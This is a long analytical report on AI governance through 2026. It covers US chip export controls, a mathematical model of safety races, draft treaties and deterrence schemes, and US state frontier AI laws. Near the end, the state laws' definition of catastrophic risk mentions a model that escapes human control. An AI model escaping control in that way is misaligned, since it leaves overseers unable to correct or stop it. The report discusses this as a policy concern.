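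### American export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has tightened and loosened its policy on chips several times. The dates below come mainly from Reuters and from Malay Mail's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | It adds chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just below the limits, and covers the overseas branches of Chinese companies |
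| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licences worldwide |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce that rule |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is about 18 months behind its best |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors charge three people with diverting about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips |
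| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

The last rule dealt with renting chips. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they could pay to use them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that renting supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute.

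Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 H100 chips. With the assumptions used above, 750 chips would take about five years to train the example model. The limit is therefore high enough for smaller customers but too low for frontier training. Chips used to recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

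Some of these measures closely resemble earlier proposals from the institutes that study existential risk. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, then at CSET, wrote about keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021, the year before the first controls. In 2023 Lennart Heim of GovAI, Janet Egan and others proposed that cloud companies check who their large customers are, because renting computing power could be a way around the 2022 controls. Biden's order then called for such checks on foreign customers. The 2026 rule also depends on customer checks. Exporters must keep records of the checks that data centres make, including on who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

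When the Commerce Department revised its controls, it asked for technical ways to stop restricted chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful models. Sastry and colleagues discuss the same idea and would do it by limiting how fast chips can communicate outside a small approved group.

The record shows that researchers had the ideas first and that at least one leader of the network entered government. It doesn't show that officials acted because of the research, and Sastry and colleagues don't claim that they did. The government also had strong motives of its own. It justified the controls on national security grounds and feared that China's military would otherwise benefit. In Malay Mail's timeline, Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, defends them as a way to preserve America's lead in AI, which is a different aim from preventing extinction.

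Later changes followed events that had little to do with research. Trump allowed the H200 sales after reaching an agreement with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The 2026 rule came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that authorities had investigated for possibly sending Nvidia chips to China. The researchers may well have influenced the design of the customer checks, but the evidence that they caused the controls themselves is much weaker.

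### Have the controls worked?

Chinese developers have come close to the leading American models despite the controls. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best publicly available proprietary models. For each open model, it identifies the day a proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 led with 368.

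Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results probably better reflect what the models can do.

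How close an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, appeared to American models depended on the test. In July 2026 it scored close to them on popular benchmarks, and Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, described it as evidence of a rapidly narrowing gap. But a British test found it far behind in cybersecurity (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and thought it matched the existing trend for Chinese models.

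All these figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon faces no ban on buying chips, so something other than export controls must explain at least that gap. The lag of leading open models at release also shows no clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3.

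A short gap doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. If copying the leaders takes less compute than overtaking them, a shortage of chips could keep China a few months behind without making it fall further back. Companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and benchmark scores don't measure how well they can do either.

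The controls were also far from complete. Reuters reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, though some may never have arrived, since Chinese officials were encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Because of these approvals, along with renting and smuggling, the results since 2022 are weak evidence of how a strictly enforced ban would work. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted in Mint, thinks even half-hearted enforcement of the 2026 rule would make a large difference.

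People who agree that chips matter still disagree about whether to sell them to China. Mowshowitz thinks it would be self-defeating to respond to good Chinese models by selling their makers the means to build better ones. Others argue that a ban gives China more reason to make its own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after 2022, and American officials hoped that selling the H200 would slow that effort. But China had been seeking independence in chips long before the controls, so the controls can't be the only reason for this work.

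If China succeeds in building its own chip supply chain, that will affect AI safety as well as its race with the United States. Compute governance depends on a few chokepoints in the supply chain, and Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China could produce a second chain outside American control. Using the chokepoints to gain an advantage may therefore eliminate them before governments can use them for safety, including in any later treaty that relies on monitoring chips.

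### Who benefits from control

Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance can be used to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Records of who computes what could reveal private or commercial information, and a regulator that knew about every large training run would be an obvious target for spies. Companies might also capture the regulator, and oppressive officials might use their control over compute to silence opponents. To limit these dangers, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, collecting as little information as possible, and using advance controls only for harms too large to compensate afterwards. They also call for legal safeguards such as public consultation, judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

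The AI Now Institute, which studies and criticises the power of technology companies, makes a broader objection. In 2025 it argued that American export controls are part of an industrial policy that serves the country's dominant AI companies. Companies and their allies had already used talk of an "AI arms race" with China to oppose a federal privacy law and antitrust reforms. Once the government treats the companies' success as a matter of national security, they can expect public support and present demands for accountability as a threat to the nation.

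This criticism fits American AI developers better than it fits chipmakers. Controls make it harder for the developers' Chinese rivals to train models, and Mint suggests that American companies could take over chips that Chinese customers had rented abroad. But Nvidia lost sales and campaigned against the restrictions. The government now shares the chipmakers' financial interest in these exports, because Trump's agreement gives it 25 per cent of the H200 sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

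According to the objection about causes, researchers should study interests like these, and Sastry and colleagues do so in part. They explain that three companies dominate cloud computing outside China, and that most major AI developers belong to one of them or depend on a partnership with one. They consider when chipmakers would profit from a limit on production, and conclude that chipmakers would probably oppose one. They also discuss slowing AI down as a serious option. But they say much less about why armed forces want AI or how companies shape the government's idea of national security. Research on compute governance therefore weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, as AI Now's work shows.

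American practice on emergency powers has departed from the safeguards in the paper. The 2026 rule took effect on publication, and the public could comment only afterwards. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but issued the rule without waiting for Congress. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as an apparent expansion of the department's legal authority. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the department maintains that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although its rule of that year did not expressly mention renting.

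Critics who fear rule by exception can fairly cite this. It is weaker evidence for their claim that talk of extinction leads to such powers, because officials pointed to competition with China to justify the rule. The powers are also subject to court review and apply to companies that trade in expensive hardware. The research poses a more indirect risk, because a government with other aims could use a method designed to monitor or disable chips for safety.

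The objection about a single humanity is the hardest to answer. Sastry and colleagues do examine who would lose. They note that a few rich countries host most of the big cloud companies' AI data centres, and that preferring to send chips to states with strong institutions would shut out many poor states. They suggest reserving subsidised computing capacity for the Global South, but export controls include no comparable measure.

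The Diffusion Rule sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that 19 countries had almost unrestricted access to chips, 25 had almost none, and all others faced a limit. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it objected, among other things, to the "second-tier" status of trading partners, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Yet the 2026 replacement requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. An American company that meets those requirements can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company needs.

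The German investment article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) quotes the analyst Neil Shah as saying that the United States has moved "from export controls to global compute governance". Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" to mean any "ideally legitimate" authority, including a coalition of governments. For data centres in Malaysia, the policymaker is now an American department, which gave them 90 days to obtain a licence or drop their large Chinese customers.

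## Proposals for agreements between states

An international agreement would bind the governments that write its limits, whereas an export control is a limit that one government sets for others. Existential-risk researchers have called for such international cooperation since Bostrom's 2002 paper. Much of their later work starts from the worry that competing developers will neglect safety.

### A model of a race

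*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turns this worry into a short mathematical model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

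A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Capability mostly decides the race if μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions if μ is small.

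In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose n teams all choose the same safety level, so that each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level once the gain equals the loss:

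se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

Safety can't exceed 1, so each team chooses the smaller of 1 and μ/(ne), the result Armstrong and colleagues give. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Four teams choose 1/4, and the chance rises to 75 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and four teams choose 1/2. Only the product of n and e matters, so halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams.

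With μ and e still at 1, letting the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent for two teams and from 75 to 80 per cent for four. For example, when everyone's capability is public, a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Treaties depend on inspections, which could also reveal capabilities, but these may not have the same effect because the teams in the model can't make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams which trusted each other more could agree to be safer than the race would otherwise allow, and inspections would then show whether they had kept their word.

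The model shows how a disaster can follow even though every team wants to avoid one. A "team" could be a company or a country, and the model doesn't distinguish the motives of shareholders from those of generals. It has no voters, courts or regulators who might punish a team for cutting corners. It represents enmity as a number, without explaining where it comes from or who profits from it. It doesn't count people outside the race, though a disaster would kill them too. Merging teams is better in most situations in the model, but the model doesn't cover what the merged team might do with its power. These simplifications are normal in an eight-page paper, but they leave out most of what a negotiator would need to know.

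### Conditions for cooperation

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe suggested six conditions that would make international cooperation on AI more likely.

| Condition | How Dafoe thought AI compared with other fields |
|---|---|
| The parties see a strong common interest in an agreement | Possibly better, if they come to fear an unrestricted race |
| They otherwise trust each other | Possibly better, since China and the West got on fairly well for rivals |
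| They agree on what counts as compliance | Worse |
| Others can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Worse, though new technology might help |
| A cheat couldn't do much damage before others reacted | Worse, though new technology might help |
| There is little to gain from cheating | Worse |

One of the two favourable conditions has since weakened, because American chip controls and the arguments used to defend them have damaged trust between the United States and China. Research on monitoring chips is an attempt to improve the fourth condition, but better monitoring won't help much if neither government wants an agreement.

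Dafoe also considered ways out of a race besides cooperation. He asked whether one side could form a winning coalition, or whether a single racer could "stabilise" the world alone, and he referred readers to a later discussion of the "desirable properties of a candidate world hegemon". He did not recommend either outcome, but governments outside the winning coalition would have good reason to worry about the answers.

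### Who benefits from talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of an AI race as a danger in addition to the race itself. They worried that competition would encourage developers to neglect safety and would make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development. The description might matter because, in the model, persuading a government that a rival's success would be a catastrophe raises e, and the teams then take fewer precautions even though the technology hasn't changed.

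Ó hÉigeartaigh was still running CSER at the time, according to *Best Paper Award*, CSER's announcement of the paper's prize. So the head of one of the main existential-risk institutes was warning about race talk three years before Cremer and Kemp published their criticism.

He and several co-authors later investigated who spread the story. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, is based on their research. It reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason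 to relax copyright rules. Palantir and Scale AI, which both told officials that China was a threat, won large Pentagon contracts.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that states should regulate their own developers as little as possible because beating a rival matters more. Companies have an obvious reason to encourage this belief, though some people who repeat it are surely sincere.

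There is little evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's main national AI strategy mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence, and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. A five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build superintelligence would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage concluding that the real race is mostly between American companies.

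Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet seem intent on such a race, at least in public. They warn that it may feel forced to join if Americans keep insisting that one is under way. But China could already be racing in secret, since a government would have good reason to hide a military project. Chinese companies are certainly competing, even if their government has other priorities. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI, and Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

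The funding behind this debate is awkward for both critics and defenders. Transformer names CSET and the research organisation RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's strategy of keeping China from reaching general AI first. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded both and is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article. Donors concerned about extinction have therefore paid for research that supported the strategy and for journalism that attacks it. They evidently don't dictate every conclusion, but a few donors have a great deal of influence over which arguments people hear.

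This research comes closer than the race model to answering the objection about causes. It identifies the companies, lobbyists and contracts that intensify competition, and it treats racing as a choice.

### An agency that certifies countries

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, several groups proposed an international agency for AI. OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues preferred a model closer to civil aviation, with an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A certified country would have to regulate its developers to an agreed standard. Members could refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries chips.

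Dafoe had already ranked such bodies by strength. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one, like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization, would also judge violations and authorise sanctions. A third kind could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control dangerous AI directly, as the Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, would have controlled nuclear materials. He noted that the great powers would have to give up a lot of power to such a body.

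Governments would give up less under the certification plan, because they would keep control of their own companies. But its sanctions work best when imposed by countries with large markets or chip factories. The United States could seriously harm a small country by refusing its goods and denying it chips, while the small country could do almost nothing in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance, because it requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons but not of the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

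### A treaty run by the United States and China

The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the articles of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that the halt has to be worldwide. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only China joined it, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

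The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The 400-billion-parameter model used earlier to illustrate compute thresholds would need 36 times as many operations as the treaty allows. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around a week to perform 10²² operations.

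A cap on computing power isn't enough if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and information from whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative.

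An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the system day to day. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. No Brazilian inspector would have the same right over an American laboratory. The council could admit other countries or invite them to join its discussions without a vote.

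The two founding members would also have more protection from the treaty's rules. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft relies partly on each country's intelligence agencies to make up for this by monitoring the other independently. Either member could also prolong the restrictions worldwide by refusing to relax them.

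Countries that stayed out could not own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence. If someone still appeared to be building it, any member could take "protective actions", including sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military attack. The draft forbids using such an attack to annex territory or change a government, and requires a public explanation. When Bostrom discussed pre-emptive force in 2002, he named no body to judge whether it was justified. The draft gives that role to a council, but a country can attack before the council reviews its decision. A council member that carried out an attack could presumably block a finding against itself.

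Critics who fear emergency powers will object to much of the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the authority to centralise chips and track researchers, but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, which would be far more dangerous to freedom. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is remote or impossible, people would live under the new powers for very little benefit. The draft also has no fixed end date, because it is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

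The treaty does answer one part of the objection about causes. Cremer and Kemp complained that people who wrote about AI seemed unwilling to stop it and treated its arrival as inevitable, whereas Scher and colleagues propose stopping it everywhere. But Scher and colleagues explain the race mainly as a collective action problem, in which each developer continues because the others do, much as in the 2013 model. They say little about how companies that would lose money from the ban might lobby to weaken it.

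Some also question whether a treaty is the right remedy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares set out the case for a ban, argues at length that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book offers much less argument that a treaty is the best response and that states need it now. Scher and colleagues fill some of this gap by comparing their plan with shorter pauses, defensive technology and using AI to do the safety research.

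Security specialists writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider traditional arms control poorly suited to general AI, and suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a halt to AI development could last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually. They think it may be more practical to steer development towards AI that helps defenders more than attackers.

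### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes an arrangement that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first through cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Great powers would have little reason to seek dominance if they knew their rivals would stop them.

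Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Yet Wang had helped to promote the idea of a race. Transformer reports that in January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War", and his company had received a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. This doesn't make the theory of deterrence wrong, but a theory that assumes rivalry between states needs to explain why companies encourage that rivalry, especially when a co-author of the theory ran such a company.

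Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly what the other can do. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win a war.

Under this arrangement, each great power decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Other countries have no formal role, although they may suffer the consequences. For example, if an American company trained its best models in Malaysia, a Chinese threat to destroy American data centres would put Malaysians in danger, and nobody would have to consult them.

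| Design | Who decides | How they enforce the decision | What other states can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that certifies countries | Member states, with most influence for large markets and chip producers | Trade restrictions | Meet the standard or lose access to markets and chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, each with a veto | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Join without a vote on the council, or give up large AI clusters |
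| Deterrence | Each great power separately | Sabotage and the threat of attack | Very little |

### Diplomacy up to 2026

By December 2026 no government had agreed to anything close to MIRI's draft. The American position was still to stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States is leading China and everyone else. One sign of a different approach was a *Wall Street Journal* report, cited by Transformer, that the United States and China were considering official talks about AI, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But Bessent had also written that the real threat to AI safety would be letting any other nation set the global standard, which suggests he may not have been ready to share control.

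Governments have found it easier to agree on broad declarations than on limits. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States, China and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on safety but did not agree on any binding rules. At a similar summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a joint statement on AI that China and dozens of other countries supported.

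MIRI's plan would also begin modestly, with transparency and confidence-building measures, before any state accepted limits. But it depends on both the United States and China, and the United States rejected even a non-binding statement in Paris.

In June 2023, UN secretary-general António Guterres supported the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. A UN process would at least include countries with no AI industry. But the secretary-general can't compel any state to join such an agency, and the states with the most advanced AI have the most to lose from independent oversight.

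### Middle powers and poorer states

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that people who worry about AI safety should stop trying to govern American and Chinese AI development from abroad. Middle powers are countries such as Germany or Japan, which are rich and influential but don't lead in AI. In Leicht's view, safety campaigners have tried to use these countries to influence what happens in the United States and China, by asking them to regulate foreign companies, lobby Washington or sign treaties.

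Leicht argues that this no longer works. A company that finds European rules too burdensome can ask the American government to retaliate, and the UN has no real power over an issue when a great power resists. According to a paper by the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, real pressure would require middle powers to threaten critical digital infrastructure in the United States, their own ally. Leicht considers the paper honest, and takes it as proof that the strategy is hopeless, since each country would gain a lot by abandoning the others. The attempt also does harm, because American politicians now dismiss safety measures as foreign interference, and middle powers distrust advisers who want them to sacrifice their own interests for the world's.

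Instead, Leicht wants campaigners to help these countries prepare for AI built elsewhere. They need better defences against criminals and terrorists who use it, and an economic plan. If AI replaces American workers, the American government can tax the companies that profit, but much of the income from replacing German workers goes to companies that Germany can't easily tax. If two countries start equally rich and one grows 3 percentage points faster each year, it will be about a third richer after a decade. With a gap of 10 points, it will be roughly two and a half times as rich.

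This is a useful correction to proposals that treat most countries only as future signatories. It examines how AI might affect people in particular countries and what their governments could do about it. But it accepts that two states will decide how AI develops. Leicht allows that middle powers could regain influence by becoming stronger, and notes that those with a large share of the chip supply chain already have some leverage, though using it would wreck their own economies. If AI really could kill everyone, better defences against fraud and unemployment would not protect middle powers, so they would still have good reason to demand a say in how it develops.

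Poorer countries have even less to bargain with. Most of them have no chip factories, and companies can ignore their markets. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, argues that no state except the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI technology, which leaves the others to choose between different forms of dependence.

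A global cap could make that exclusion permanent, because it would take effect while the United States and China had the most capable models, the most chips and the most experienced researchers. India has raised a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never joined. Its officials have used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" for a system that lets five states keep the bomb and forbids it to others. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on that treaty and promise to preserve access to safe uses of AI, but they let the two most powerful countries decide what is safe.

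Other critics doubt that the danger justifies such sacrifices. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), who works at the University of Tunis, re-examines the claims that self-improving AI leads to superintelligence and superintelligence to human extinction. Readers in Tunisia have a practical reason to check each claim, because if one is false, countries that have hardly begun to use AI would give up future benefits to prevent something that was never going to happen. The German group AlgorithmWatch objects to treating superintelligence as humanity's most urgent question, ahead of democracy, corporate accountability and the limits of the planet.

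Talk of an AI arms race divides humanity in another way. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a study of American rhetoric about AI and China, argues that this idea is deeply racialised and that earlier critics had paid little attention to this. Appeals to protect all of humanity are hard to reconcile with language that treats one of its largest populations as the threat.

Defenders of a treaty between the United States and China can reply, with good reason, that no agreement can stop superintelligence without both states, and that neither is likely to join one that lets smaller countries outvote it. Poor countries already have no say over American and Chinese laboratories, and extinction would kill their citizens too. If the risk is as high as Scher and colleagues believe, Brazil or Kenya might sensibly prefer an unequal treaty to none.

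That reply justifies giving the United States and China a veto over limits on their own laboratories, but not the sole power to approve medium-sized training runs in other countries or decide when the restrictions end. The draft presents denying chips to outsiders as a way to protect "all life on Earth", yet gives two governments nearly all the votes. Hobson and Corry had warned that powerful states would end up speaking for humanity. A treaty could reduce this problem without losing American or Chinese support by, for example, letting countries with no frontier laboratories elect some council members and appeal when inspectors refuse a request.

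## Regulation of frontier AI and the experts who shape it

A single legislature can regulate the AI companies that do business in its territory, without the agreement between rival governments that a treaty needs. By July 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The laws closely resemble a proposal that governance researchers and AI company staff published together in 2023.

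### The proposal of 2023

Governments often regulate a technology where people use it, for example in hospitals or banks. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that this is too late for frontier models. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so they may discover a dangerous ability only after release. Users also find ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week other people had posted them on several websites.

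Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules that apply while a company is still developing a model. Under their proposed standards, developers would test a model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, base the decision to release it on the results, and keep checking it, perhaps every three months, as users discover new things it can do. Regulators would also need to see what companies are building, which they could do through compulsory disclosure, audits and whistleblowers. Someone would have to enforce the standards through voluntary certification, fines or licences.

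Licensing was the strictest option. A licence to release a model would work much like the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would go further, requiring permission before training starts. Anderljung and colleagues thought this was worth considering because thieves can steal a model before release, and a company can use it internally without ever releasing it. They compared such a model to an experimental aircraft, which needs a special certificate in the United States before testing. They thought licences might burden developers too much in 2023 and would make sense only for the riskiest activities.

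A company also has to know in advance whether the rules will cover a planned model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations of training compute as one possible threshold, but noted that better algorithms would make it outdated. They suggested lowering it automatically, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. They also noted that someone could publish a model just below the threshold for others to train further.

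Anderljung and colleagues considered the politics of their plan. They recognised that licences might concentrate power in the companies that held them. Regulators would depend on those companies for expertise and might come to serve their interests, and a corrupt or authoritarian government might abuse its control over AI. To keep regulators independent, they suggested involving many interest groups in writing the rules and making officials wait before working for a company they had regulated.

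### What three states made law

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its replacement, SB 53, was the country's first law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which goes significantly further because it requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

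All three laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. The comparison below draws on the text of the California and New York laws and on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
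|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
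| Whistleblowers | Legal protection | No provision | Legal protection and an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Authority that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

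According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights, decides whether to release a model and manages the risks of using it internally. The developer must follow this framework. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. California requires a separate, confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

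The laws partly close one loophole that Anderljung and colleagues identified, because they count later training towards the threshold. If a developer takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the rules apply. But the threshold doesn't fall automatically. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited in MIRI's draft treaty, training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years for the same capability.

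None of the laws includes the strictest part of the 2023 proposal, a requirement that a regulator approve a model's safety before a company releases it. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control. They don't specify how likely such an incident has to be before a company must hold a model back, so each company chooses that threshold itself.

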